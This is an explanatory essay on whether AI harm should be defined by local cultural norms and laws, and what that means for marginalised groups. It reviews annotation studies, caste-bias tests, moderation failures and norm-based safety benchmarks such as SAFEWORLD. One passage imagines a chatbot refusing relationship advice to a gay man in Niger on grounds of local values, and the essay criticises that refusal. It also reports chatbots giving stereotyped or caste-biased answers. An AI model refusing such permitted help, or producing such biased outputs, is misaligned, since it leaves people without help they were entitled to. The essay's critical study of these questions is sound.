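# Defining AI harm by local values, and the protection of marginalised groups

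## Why can respecting local values conflict with protecting marginalised people?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds systems to read, classify, translate or generate language, such as chatbots. Companies that offer these systems to the public try to keep them from producing harmful output, such as insults, dangerous instructions or advice that leaves someone worse off. Some output, such as a wrong drug dose, is harmful in any society, but much of what counts as harmful depends on where the user lives. A joke about a prophet, or an opinion on whether a grown daughter should obey her father, can seem ordinary in one society and deeply offensive in another. Applying a single standard everywhere imposes the values of the people who wrote it. A company can avoid this by adopting each society's own standard, but it then also adopts that society's treatment of women, lower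 castes, religious minorities and gay people.

### Culture, language, state and majority

A culture is the shared practices, beliefs and values of a group. Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, describe it as both a group's way of life and the lens through which its members understand what others say. A marginalised group has less power or protection in a society because of, for example, its members' sex, caste, ethnicity, religion, disability or sexuality. Some marginalised people, such as lesbians in a small indigenous community, belong to a culture that is itself a minority or that outsiders dominate. They are usually called an internal minority, and they may need protection both from their own community and from outsiders who try to correct it.

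Researchers seldom measure culture directly, and instead use a proxy that is easier to count. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, looked at 57 papers on culture in NLP from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality as the proxy. In 28% of the papers, the researchers conceded that their proxy was too coarse to capture variation within a group.

Language is another common but poor substitute. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a medical question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. These people share most of a language but differ in their beliefs about health. Conversely, Hershcovich and colleagues give the Nordic countries as an example of a fairly homogeneous culture spread over several languages.

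A state's law can change while its culture stays the same. Homosexuality was already heavily stigmatised in Niger, but it was legal until June 2026. The country's military rulers then introduced a penal code that punishes it with five to ten years in prison, as the Associated Press reported in *Niger military junta introduces new penal code criminalizing homosexuality* (2026). Presumably few people's beliefs changed when the code took effect. Some laws against homosexuality also did not originate locally. *Pride Month*, a 2026 review by ILGA World, the worldwide federation of LGBTI organisations, reports that Botswana has only now removed the last of its colonial-era provisions against same-sex acts.

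It is easy to mistake the values of a culture's majority for the values of the whole culture. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka, quoted in *Epistemic Subordination* (2026), observed that a state "unavoidably promotes certain cultural identities, and thereby disadvantages others". Software can do the same through a definition that seems harmless. *FanarGuard* (2025), which presents a moderation filter for Arabic chatbots, defines cultural awareness as conformity with norms that people widely recognise within Arab societies. But the people bound by a widely recognised norm may resent it, and they are Arabs too. Zhou and colleagues, drawing on sociolinguistics, describe culture as something people constantly make and remake in dealing with one another. If that is right, a woman who argues against a custom of her own society is still taking part in its culture.

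### The conflict as Hershcovich and colleagues stated it

Hershcovich and colleagues address the problem as part of a wider survey, which distinguishes four cultural differences that matter for language technology: style, the background knowledge speakers take for granted, the topics people care about, and values. Differences in values can set members of the same culture against each other, but differences in style rarely do. For example, a Polish speaker can politely offer help in the imperative, which would sound rude in English, and a chatbot that learns this wrongs nobody.

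A culture's values shape what its people treat as normal, taboo or illegal. Where religion prohibits alcohol, an application built around beer reviews may offend. Users therefore "deserve technologies that are suitable to the culture that they belong to", and developers should preserve that culture's values in the model. But a model learns from what members of the culture have written, including their prejudices, so sexism in society leads to sexism in models. Hershcovich and colleagues therefore accept that working against bias means trying to shift "existing cultures into hopefully more equitable ones".

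The researchers call a developer's position "impossible" because the developer has to preserve and correct the same material. They think it is dangerous for members of one culture to impose their values on another, which continues a colonial habit, but also dangerous to leave marginalised groups exposed to bias that developers could reduce. They advise developers to collaborate with members of the culture, whom they regard as best equipped to judge which parts of it can appropriately be challenged. They say none of the training strategies they survey offers a simple solution. They decline to say which values should prevail, writing that "It is not our place to settle this conflict".

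Their wording does tilt the question slightly. In the closing ethics statement they set researchers' ethical values, "such as social equity", against multicultural acceptance, as if equality belonged to the researchers and the norm to the culture. People inside every society dispute its inequalities, usually long before a software company arrives. What the company does is add weight to one side of an argument already under way, and it does so whether it adopts the dominant norm or rejects it. (Whether respect for a culture obliges anyone to accept its inequalities is a question for moral philosophy, and a later section takes it up.)

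Four years on, researchers still disagree about whether to align models with local values. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should not align models with populations' actual values. They would let local culture govern language, register, conventions and a wide range of legitimate trade-offs, as long as models meet fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reports training models on national preferences, but also includes a warning that the practice could entrench biased or harmful content "under the guise of representativeness".

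### Harm to a culture and harm to its members

A model can harm a culture, and it can harm a person who belongs to one. The research literature often puts both under one name. Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022), in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "cultural incongruencies" for the failures that occur when assumptions built into a system clash with the norms of the place where people use it. They list five harms:

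- Cultural barriers: the system works worse for some cultures, as when a virtual assistant cannot follow a dialect or an image recogniser cannot identify a woomera, an Australian spear thrower.
- Imposing hegemonic classifications: the developers' own categories sort people and things in societies that have different ones.
- Safety gaps: safeguards miss local dangers, as when a moderation filter lets through a slur that only local people would recognise.
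- Violating cultural values: the output breaks a norm that matters to a community, for instance by mixing sacred words with profane ones.
- Cultural erasure: the system omits or flattens a people's history and identity. Their example is an image generator that draws a mosque when someone asks it to symbolise Islam.

Respecting local values can conflict with protecting marginalised people when the harm is a violation of cultural values, because that category doesn't test whether the norm is fair. Suppose a community holds that a wife owes her husband obedience, and a chatbot tells a wife that she may refuse him. The output counts as a harm because it breaks a norm that matters to the community, yet it may be the most useful thing anyone has told her. With safety gaps, the two aims call for the same remedy. Slurs often target marginalised people, and only someone with local knowledge can tell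 the developer that a word is a slur. Erasure harms the whole culture, including its marginalised members.

A definition made for testing models has the same difficulty. In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) write that cultural harm arises when models "misrepresent or normalize values, identities, and practices" in ways that conflict with a group's norms. Read literally, this means a model causes cultural harm if it treats a gay couple as normal where local norms condemn them. They clearly do not intend that. They class a hostile question about homosexual couples exploiting the adoption system as "general harm", since it can affect people in many cultures, and keep "cultural harm" for attacks on a particular people, such as a question about how Bengalis exploit the poor. Oddly, this means that insulting gay Bengalis for being Bengali is a cultural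 harm, but insulting them for being gay is not, even when the insult comes from other Bengalis who justify it by their culture's norms.

Defining harm relative to a culture is now established in the field. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 375 papers and sorts them by the ability each tried to measure or improve. One of its nine categories is cultural safety and harm reduction, defined as the ability to understand, censor, correct or avoid harmful text "in accordance with a target culture or cultures". Under that definition, whoever speaks for the target culture decides what the system will suppress.

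### A request for relationship advice

A man in Niamey, the capital of Niger, has been with his boyfriend for two years. He tells a chatbot that he would like them to live together but that his boyfriend goes quiet whenever the subject comes up, and he asks how to raise it. Under Niger's new code, the man risks prison, as does anyone who officiates at, organises or witnesses a same-sex marriage. ILGA World counted 65 United Nations member states that criminalised consensual same-sex acts in May 2026, and *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90* (Stewart, 2026) gave the same total in November.

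The chatbot might give him the advice it would give anyone, which is to choose a calm moment, explain what living together would mean to him, ask what worries his partner, and perhaps see a counsellor or talk to his family. This treats him as the equal of any other user, and it may be all he needs if he knows the law and only wants help with a conversation. But it could also get him arrested, because a counsellor or a brother can report him. If the chatbot goes on to suggest a small wedding with friends, it puts the friends in danger too. The danger comes from assuming he lives in a country where the advice is safe to follow, not from hostility. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) contains a rubric for grading replies to LGBTQ+ writers, and a reply that overlooks the writer's risks fails its question about safety.

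Or the chatbot might refuse because such relationships go against his society's values. That suits the government and the neighbours who think the relationship shameful, and it may keep the company out of trouble. The man has already put such things in writing, though one could argue that a refusal protects him by discouraging him from doing so again. He still has his problem, and the chatbot has repeated the condemnation he hears elsewhere.

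How much he loses if a chatbot refuses to help depends on who else he could ask. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for health and relationship advice. Some LGBTQ+ participants turned to a chatbot because they had no one else. A lesbian participant in a rural, religious area said she would be more comfortable with a chatbot than with a person who might be biased. Still, the LGBTQ+ participants were on average about ten percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in the relationship scenarios, so the survey does not show that LGBTQ+ people in general turn to chatbots for comfort. Most of the participants also lived in countries where same-sex relations are legal, such as the United States, South Africa and the United Kingdom. People in countries that criminalise same-sex relations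 probably have fewer confidants and would lose more by a refusal, but this is an inference from the survey, not a finding.

It would be better for the chatbot to help the man in Niamey plan the conversation, warn him of the risks and leave the decision to him. It would tell him that the law now punishes same-sex relations, that a counsellor or relative could expose him, and that a record of the chat might too. One survey participant avoided telling chatbots about his gender or sexuality because he feared the government might be tracking transgender people, and the man in Niamey has more reason to worry about this.

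This reply has its own drawbacks. A man who has lived with the stigma all his life may find the warning patronising. The legal information may also be out of date. If the model's training ended before June 2026, he would read that he was breaking no law, while old information about Saint Lucia, which has recently decriminalised same-sex acts, would frighten someone for nothing. People who regard the relationship as wrong will see any help as taking sides. The reply might also be illegal in some countries, since ILGA World reports that Kazakhstan and Belarus have banned sharing information on "non-traditional sexual orientations".

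### Knowing a norm and endorsing it

The replies differ in how they use what the model has learned about Niger. Cultural knowledge means knowing a society's norms and laws without taking a side on them, while cultural endorsement means judging or advising as if those norms were correct. The ordinary advice is given without cultural knowledge. The refusal involves both knowledge and endorsement. The warning requires more knowledge than the refusal, including who might report the man and what the penalty is, but it involves no endorsement. Chakraborty and colleagues also separate the two in their list, with one heading for knowing and using facts about a culture and another for behaving in agreement with its values.

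In practice, respecting local norms can turn into imposing them. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) describes a system that supplies a model with the norms relevant to a request. When someone asks about sunscreen, for example, the model adds recommendations on culturally appropriate clothing. Many users would welcome this, but for a woman trying to get away from a dress code, the model would be recommending that same dress code when she had only asked about sunscreen.

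Common ways of scoring models can reward them for following harmful local norms. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how often models identify a culture's norm in a constrained format with how often their freely written answers align with it. When given only the country, the models scored between 75.6% and 87.3% in the constrained format and between 58.2% and 74.5% in free answers. Developers will naturally see this gap as a shortfall to close, which is reasonable for norms about table manners. But if a norm condemns the person asking, a model that knows the norm and does not act on it may be doing the right thing, and its alignment score would still fall. When the researchers gave the models a false norm, alignment dropped to between 16.2% and 42.9%, lower than when the models had no cultural information. Whoever describes a culture to a model can therefore strongly influence its advice.

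A chatbot can also endorse a view that goes against the local norm. *FINEST* (2026) reproduces a chatbot's reply to a user who asked whether Koreans view homosexuality negatively. The reply reports religious disapproval and a prohibition in military criminal law, then calls that law an example of discrimination and hate. Many readers will agree, but the user had asked what Koreans think. The reply also lists the legalisation of same-sex marriage among Korea's advances, although Korea had not legalised it.

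Knowledge is less neutral than the definition suggests. Some systems search the web for statements of the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted". Zhou and colleagues argue that such systems can only learn stereotypes, because the text records what its writers assume about a group. One such statement is "Nigeriens reject homosexuality", which generalises about a group that includes the man in Niamey.

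He may also ask whether he is doing anything wrong, which a description of local norms can't answer. A chatbot could accurately say only that many of his neighbours think he is, but he would probably take that as a yes. If it tells him no, it contradicts a norm that his neighbours hold and his government enforces. It could also decline to judge, but if he had just seen it give its opinion on another couple's quarrel, he would draw his own conclusion from the refusal.

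## Can one definition of harm fit every society?

A company could try to avoid taking on each society's prejudices by applying one definition of harm everywhere. One of the two main objections is that people in different societies disagree too much about what is harmful for any one definition to suit them all. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because people disagree with their compatriots almost as much as with foreigners. There is strong evidence for the other objection, which is that the definitions now in use fail particular people, many of them marginalised.

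### How much people disagree about offensive language

Researchers study these disagreements by giving the same posts to annotators in several countries. Annotators label examples, for instance as offensive or harmless, to train or test a system. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 40 English-language social media comments on a five-point scale, and at least three people in every region rated each comment. The researchers chose many of the comments because earlier annotators had disagreed about them.

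*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same participants, found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale starting at zero, participants from Arab countries gave the highest average score, 1.19, while those from Oceania and from East Asia and Vietnam gave the lowest, 0.80. Giving half of the participants a written definition of extremely offensive language narrowed the gaps between regions but did not close them, so a company probably can't remove the disagreement just by writing clearer instructions.

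Still, where someone lived was a weak predictor of how they would rate a comment. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the scores, while country accounted for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. People who cared more than their compatriots about physical and emotional harm to others tended to find the comments more offensive, but a country's average level of such concern had no significant effect. Davani and colleagues also found low agreement both within regions (0.09 to 0.14) and between them (0.09 to 0.11), on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce.

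In an earlier, simpler study, *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (2018), Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues collected 18,125 ratings from crowd workers in 50 countries. They likewise found that ratings differed between countries, but differed more between individuals. Sharing a language doesn't produce agreement either. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators sorted posts into hate, offensive and neutral. On a similar scale, agreement within each language ranged from 0.36 to 0.65, with an average of 0.47.

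In one study, groups from different countries disagreed about hate speech only slightly more than randomly mixed groups did. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and the United States decide whether 1,580 English posts were hate speech. Five people in each country labelled each post, and the majority set the country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts, but five labels have more chances to differ than two. Any two countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the United Kingdom. When the researchers ignored nationality and drew two groups of five at random from the 25 labels on each post, the groups agreed on about 81%. Sorting people by country therefore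 added, on average, only about two percentage points of disagreement to the 19 that would have arisen anyway.

These results count against national definitions of harm as well as a worldwide one. If a company replaced its global rule with a Brazilian rule in Brazil, it would still overrule a great many Brazilians. (Some researchers instead train models to predict the disagreement itself.)

The studies probably understate the effect of culture, though. All participants in the 21-country study read English well, and the comments came from English-language datasets, so participants would rarely have seen insults aimed at groups in their own country. Lee and colleagues collected some of their posts locally, and average agreement between countries was lower for these (76.2%) than for posts from an existing, mostly American dataset (80.5%).

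Davani and colleagues also found that regions disagreed more about comments that mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion than about other comments. Wrong decisions about these comments are the most likely to hurt a marginalised person. One comment blamed feminism for the existence of transgender athletes and students. Most raters from Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania called it offensive, but most raters from the other four regions, including Western Europe, did not. It seems unlikely that Arab and North American raters all objected for the same reason. Some may have thought the comment insulted transgender people, and others may have disliked the subject. A developer who has only the labels can't tell which reason a rater had.

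The same problem arises when most annotators in a country agree. In Lee and colleagues' data, Australian annotators labelled a post containing a slur for Aboriginal people as hate speech, but American and Singaporean annotators did not, presumably because few of them knew the word. Here the local label protects Aboriginal people better. Another post complained that Malays, a minority in Singapore, act "holier than thou". Australian and British annotators called it hateful, but Singaporeans, who know far more about how Malays live there, did not. They may have been right to see it as a mild grumble, or most of them may have shared the complaint. Lee and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups within Singapore, and they recommend that others do so.

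A worldwide standard may be closer to Western judgements or to those of other regions. When Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4, a now long outdated OpenAI model, its judgements matched American labels 80.6% of the time and Singaporean labels 74.7% of the time. Naming the country in the question made little difference. But Davani and colleagues found that Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores comments for toxicity, agreed most with raters from Latin America and Arab countries. They suggest this is because companies recruit so many data labellers from the Global South. A system's standard depends on who labelled its data, and the labellers may come from a different part of the world than the system's owners.

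People in different countries partly agree about harm. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries about the severity of harmful content. Across countries, the ratings rose exponentially as the content became worse. So people in all these countries consider the worst content far worse than less serious content, even where they rate particular items differently.

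### What students in Ghana, Nigeria and India considered harmful

A survey can reveal disagreement only about the material its designers chose. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) let participants find the harms themselves. They studied text-to-image models, which turn a written description, or prompt, into a picture. They used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Their four partners were the University of Cape Coast in Ghana, Bayero University Kano in Nigeria, St Joseph Engineering College in Karnataka and Lovely Professional University in Punjab. The researchers chose partners outside capitals and India's major metropolitan centres to reach participants whom earlier work had missed.

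Each university could recruit up to 200 students, with up to 15 of its lecturers as supervisors. The students first attended workshops on AI safety, where they discussed what people around them would object to. Some students in Nigeria, for example, considered a picture of a cat's eye harmful because people there associate cats with witchcraft. Each student then wrote prompts, looked at the 12 images that several models produced for each prompt, and submitted any that seemed harmful, along with the type of harm and the group it targeted. The students submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and images.

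| Place | Prompt-image pairs | Identified submitters |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 6,565 | 81 |
| Nigeria | 5,152 | 183 |
| Karnataka | 7,536 | 140 |
| Punjab | 6,886 | 120 |
| Total | 26,139 | 524 |

The real number of students may be higher, since 58% of the records from Karnataka have lost the submitter's identity.

Rastogi and colleagues compared the results with Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online challenge that used the same interface and drew an estimated 57% of its participants from North America. The two collections had only 83 prompts in common. The local students mentioned culturally specific things in 58% of their prompts, compared with 74% in the online challenge, but the things they mentioned were more varied, with more about food, ritual, places and social relations and less about art. The comparison is rough because one person wrote a large part of the online collection.

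The submission form offered four types of harm: sexual content, violence, stereotypes and bias, and hate symbols and harassment. Students who thought none of these fitted could choose "other" and explain. Rastogi and colleagues use these explanations to describe what they call normative dissonance, a mismatch between the harms that safety guidelines usually list and the moral boundaries of the students' communities. Students wrote comments on 15.3% of submissions overall but on only 0.3% of those from Nigeria. The researchers therefore left Nigeria out of this analysis, so the findings come from Ghana, Karnataka and Punjab.

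Many of the comments concerned religion. Students objected to pictures of a Hindu eating beef in front of an elephant-headed god, the Quran with pork, Muslims gambling in Mecca, and a Sikh smoking beside the water of the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Some objected to worshippers wearing sandals in a temple, or to gods the model had drawn inaccurately. A filter that looks for nudity, violence and hate symbols would probably accept all these pictures, although many believers would find them more upsetting than a picture of a fight.

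Other comments concerned law and custom. One student flagged a picture of people keeping a peacock as a pet, which is illegal in India, and another a picture of the national flag used as a couch cover. A student in Karnataka asked for a picture of Indian children greeting their elders with respect and got a child shaking an elder's hand rather than touching the elder's feet, which is the respectful greeting. Students in Ghana flagged a man waving with his left hand, and Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, which is taboo. Students in Punjab flagged bad omens such as broken mirrors and black cats crossing a road.

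It isn't obvious that a developer should treat all of this as harm. The handshake is a factual mistake about a custom, and a better-informed model would correct it without forbidding anything. A broken mirror may unsettle a superstitious person, but a model that refused to draw one would annoy many more people, including many in Punjab. Rastogi and colleagues use their term only to describe the mismatch and leave open how a model should respond.

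They also don't discuss what would happen to minorities if a developer blocked everything that students had flagged, though several of their examples raise the question. In one, a Christian choir sings carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad. Christians and Muslims are both minorities in India, and a filter that blocked the picture might spare the feelings of one group by treating the other's worship as an offence. In another, a Bengali couple eats meat during the festival of Durga Puja. Hindus in much of India avoid meat on those days, but for many Bengali Hindus fish and meat are part of the celebration. A filter that enforced the rule against meat would impose one Indian custom on people who follow another.

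The research team also gave supervisors examples of prompts that had uncovered new regional harms. Two of them asked for pictures of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, supporting people of all genders or representing the third gender, a category that Indian law recognises. The paper doesn't explain what was harmful about the images. If they mocked transgender people, the flag protects a minority. But if the student found it insulting to associate the prime minister with transgender people, the flag reflects prejudice against them, and a developer who acted on it would build that prejudice into the filter.

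Elsewhere the students clearly identified harm to marginalised groups, or to whole peoples. A request for "a religious Indian" produced only Hindus. The models associated Kashmiris with violence, and they drew homes and streets in the students' regions as poor and dirty even when the prompt suggested wealth. When a student in Ghana asked for an Ewe surgeon (the Ewe are a West African people), the model drew a white man operating on a sheep. Another picture showed the Bunts, a community in Karnataka, in "tribal clothing", which Rastogi and colleagues list as demeaning. The picture was wrong, but calling it demeaning is unflattering to people who do belong to tribes.

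The participants were all university students, so they were younger and better educated than their neighbours and had probably seen more Western media. The researchers used a language model to sort the comments into themes, and they acknowledge that it may have missed some non-Western themes. Each example shows that somebody objected to an image, but not how many others in the community would agree.

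### Discrimination that American tests leave out

A safety standard can't protect people from a form of discrimination that nobody considered when writing it. One example is caste, a hereditary system, strongest in South Asia, that ranks groups from Brahmins at the top down to Dalits, whom others long treated as untouchable. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), one of the most widely used bias tests, comes from the United States and has no questions about caste, so a model could answer every question correctly and still be biased against Dalits. The test describes two people and asks, for example, which one is forgetful. Often the description doesn't contain the answer, so a fair model should reply that it is unknown, while a biased model picks the person who fits a stereotype.

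Researchers have since built versions for other countries, including KoBBQ for Korea and BharatBBQ for India, which does cover caste. *FairI Tales* (2025) is another Indian test of bias and stereotypes. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group names in questions from BBQ and BharatBBQ with indirect descriptions, because models have learned to be careful with explicit labels. A Brahmin, for instance, is described as someone who wears a janeu, the sacred thread. In one of the paper's examples, a small open model declined to answer when the question mentioned a Muslim or a man called Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer about a person who prays five times a day.

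Vedula and colleagues measured six kinds of bias in 11 models and found that caste bias was the most severe and gender bias the least. Developers have worked on gender bias for years but have seldom measured caste bias, which may explain the difference. Showing the models a few examples of fair answers reduced hidden bias by 79% overall, but caste bias was still four times as high as any other kind. The caste result has less support than the others, because only ten people in India checked that the clues about caste really suggested the group in question, compared with 100 people from around the world for the other clues.

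The bias also appears in tasks that people might give a chatbot. *Sima AIunty* (2026) asked five models to rate possible marriage partners and varied each candidate's caste and income. The models rated same-caste matches highest. Their ratings fell as the distance between the two castes grew, and Dalits received an additional penalty. One of the five was BharatGPT, an Indian model, so building a model locally does not by itself solve the problem. Many Indian families would prefer a match within their caste, so a test of alignment with local preferences might count these ratings as a success.

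Discrimination rooted in one society also occurs in others. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), which examines caste and religion, cites a California civil-rights agency's case against the technology company Cisco Systems. The agency alleged that managers in Silicon Valley had discriminated against an engineer because he was a Dalit. An American standard that omits caste can therefore fail people in America, as would a system that applied caste protections only for users in India.

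Problems with image models often appear when the prompt doesn't specify a group. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held focus groups about these models with experts from South Asian communities. According to a summary by Rastogi and colleagues, the participants thought the models erased parts of their cultures, exaggerated clichés and treated the dominant culture as the default. For example, a model that always draws a Hindu when asked for "a religious Indian" is treating the dominant culture as the default. Its pictures would pass a test that only checks whether India appears, and they would please people who think of India as a Hindu country. An Indian Muslim would be more likely to notice the problem.

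Translating an existing test isn't enough to fix these omissions. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which presents a set of hate-speech tests for Southeast Asian languages, reports discussions with its Indonesian annotators about disputed items. Sentences that followed the English word for word sounded unnatural, and some insults had no Indonesian equivalent. Annotators from two cities also disagreed about whether an ordinary word, "dan", was too formal for an online insult.

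### Ordinary speech flagged, and abuse missed

A safety system can make two opposite mistakes with a minority's language, flagging harmless speech and missing abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) argues that both happen because systems judge a message by its words and style instead of by what it does. A system that has learned to associate certain words or grammar with abuse will flag anyone who uses them. It will also overlook abuse that doesn't resemble its training examples, such as a polite sentence that denies a people's humanity.

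The first mistake is well documented. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that systems trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was written in African American English. Annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when they knew the author's probable dialect, which suggests that part of the bias came from the annotators. In another study, a toxicity tool rated many accounts of prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The drag queens were using insults playfully, to cope with hostility from others.

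Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, cause similar problems. In tests published in 2021, four systems correctly judged only about 18% to 40% of harmless posts that contained one, although they handled ordinary swearing almost perfectly. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) presents attitudes to reclaimed language as mixed within communities, and argues that automated moderation doesn't capture this variety. A company that allowed a slur whenever a member of the group used it would be siding with some members against others.

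There is less evidence that the same people suffer from both mistakes. Most studies of over-flagging concern dialects of English, while most studies of missed abuse concern languages with little training data. Sabadin and colleagues admit that they mainly infer the overlap from the common cause. Their best direct evidence is a second, 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A system trained on these annotators' labels would learn both mistakes.

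In their own experiment, Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is safe. Some of the test posts were harmless but resembled hate, such as a post that quotes an insult in order to reject it. The others were hateful but contained no slurs or swearing. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart.

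More capable models did not help everyone equally. For each guard model, the researchers estimated how often it would rank a hateful post above a harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. Across nine of the languages, the average score rose from 0.65 for the smallest model to 0.81 for each of the two larger ones. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54. A company that upgraded its filter and checked only the average score would conclude that it now protected users better, even though little had changed for Arabic speakers.

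One guard model, PolyGuard, appeared to make both mistakes most often in Arabic. It flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic posts, more than in any other language, and missed 15.9% of the hateful ones, against at most 5.7% in every other language except Hindi. The second figure is stronger evidence, because the differences between languages in PolyGuard's false alarms were no larger than chance would produce. Arabic is also a major world language, so this is weak evidence about minority dialects. The word list recognised no Hindi in Latin script, so it flagged none of those posts, whether harmless or hateful. If only false alarms were counted, Hindi speakers would seem to be the best treated group.

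People can die when platforms miss abusive content. Sabadin and colleagues cite a Facebook-commissioned assessment that the company did too little before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta, Facebook's owner, failed to deal properly with content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, and that its algorithms amplified that content.

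One proposed remedy is to define harm by behaviour, such as demanding money, asking for secrecy or isolating someone. These acts occur in every language, so a definition built on them could be a good candidate for worldwide use. But the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old, is a warning sign of grooming if it comes from an unknown adult and harmless if it comes from an older sister planning a surprise present. A system that looks only at the words will treat both cases alike.

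Sabadin and colleagues hypothesise that a system that recognises behaviour would separate harmful messages from harmless lookalikes about as well as a native speaker, in every language it serves. They also hypothesise that its performance would vary less between languages. Neither hypothesis has had a real test. In the experiment, five existing systems fell short of the standard in the first hypothesis, but that doesn't establish that a behavioural system would meet it. For grooming, coercion and scams, the necessary test sets don't exist yet. All three researchers disclose ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops such systems.

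A behavioural definition would not remove disagreement over values. If a father forbids his adult daughter to message her friends, some people will say he is isolating her and others will say he is doing his duty as a father. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes such judgements. Even if everyone agreed that isolating a person is harmful, someone would still have to decide whether the father is doing that.

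### Which parts of a definition could be worldwide

*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) examines online hate in three of Singapore's language communities over a single year. The targets differed sharply between languages, but people portrayed them as threats in much the same ways and appealed to similar moral ideas. AI models labelled the posts and may have missed differences that native speakers would have noticed. If the pattern holds, a company could have one rule against inciting hatred of a group and rely on local people to identify the groups at risk and the words used against them.

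With that division, a worldwide rule could cover caste, and moderators in London would not have to recognise a slur for Aboriginal Australians without help. The division would not settle what to do about the picture of a Sikh smoking at the Golden Temple, because it attacks nobody and some Sikhs do smoke.

A worldwide standard harms marginalised people if it leaves out caste or classes a minority's ordinary speech as abuse, and stricter enforcement would only harm them more. Using local knowledge to correct these errors, or to identify slurs that would otherwise be missed, serves both equality and local culture, so developers do not always have to choose between them. But local knowledge is not enough when the local judgement may itself be prejudiced, as with the complaint about Malays or the pictures of Modi. Learning more about Singapore or India would help a developer understand these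 disputes, but the developer would still have to take a side.

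## What happens when local norms and laws define what is safe?

A developer who doesn't want to take sides can write down each society's norms and laws and call a chatbot safe if its answers respect them. This works well for table manners and drone permits, but less well when a rule disadvantages the person asking, because the developer has defined safety as following the rule. The published examples include few such cases, but the definitions and instructions behind them allow many more.

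### Turning norms into a safety test

*SAFEWORLD* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and detailed system for defining safety by local norms and laws. One of its examples is a green hat, which is an ordinary present in most countries but an insulting one in China because it hints at a partner's infidelity. Under the paper's definition, a chatbot gives an unsafe answer if it helps someone choose the hat without mentioning this.

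To build a database of guidelines, the researchers first had GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date, draft 100 for each of the 50 most populous countries. They asked it for "sensitive" norms and "strict" laws that differ from those of other countries. These instructions favour unusual restrictions. A ban on discrimination at work, which dozens of countries share, is less likely to be included than a peculiar rule about marriage.

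Two language models then judged whether each guideline was well known in its country, and three people from the country checked each norm that remained. The researchers couldn't afford human checks for the laws, so they relied on the models, whose judgements had correlated closely with human ones (0.92) in a trial of 50 examples. Finally, they asked GPT-4-turbo for regional and ethnic variations and checked those too. The database holds 7,447 norms and 6,652 laws and policies. In Yin and colleagues' breakdown by country, all the norms come from just 25 countries, partly because qualified annotators were hard to find elsewhere. Afghanistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia are represented only by their laws.

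These checks establish, at best, that a rule exists. The annotators did not have to say whether it was fair or whom it burdened.

From the database the researchers produced 2,342 test queries, each with a short scenario and a question. There are four types, which differ in the response they call for:

- Specific answer: the user is breaking a rule in a named place, and the model should point it out. In one query, a visitor to Tokyo has flown a drone in a park where the city bans them.
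- Comprehensive answer: the query names no place, and the model should list places where the plan would cause trouble. A shop owner, for example, wants to paint a mural facing a historic landmark.
- Refusal: the user compares cultures or legal systems, or wants to impose one group's rules on another, and the model should avoid answering directly.
- Direct answer: nobody is breaking a rule, and the model should simply help. An Argentine family wants side dishes to go with locro, a stew.

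The last type matters because a model could otherwise do well by warning everybody about everything.

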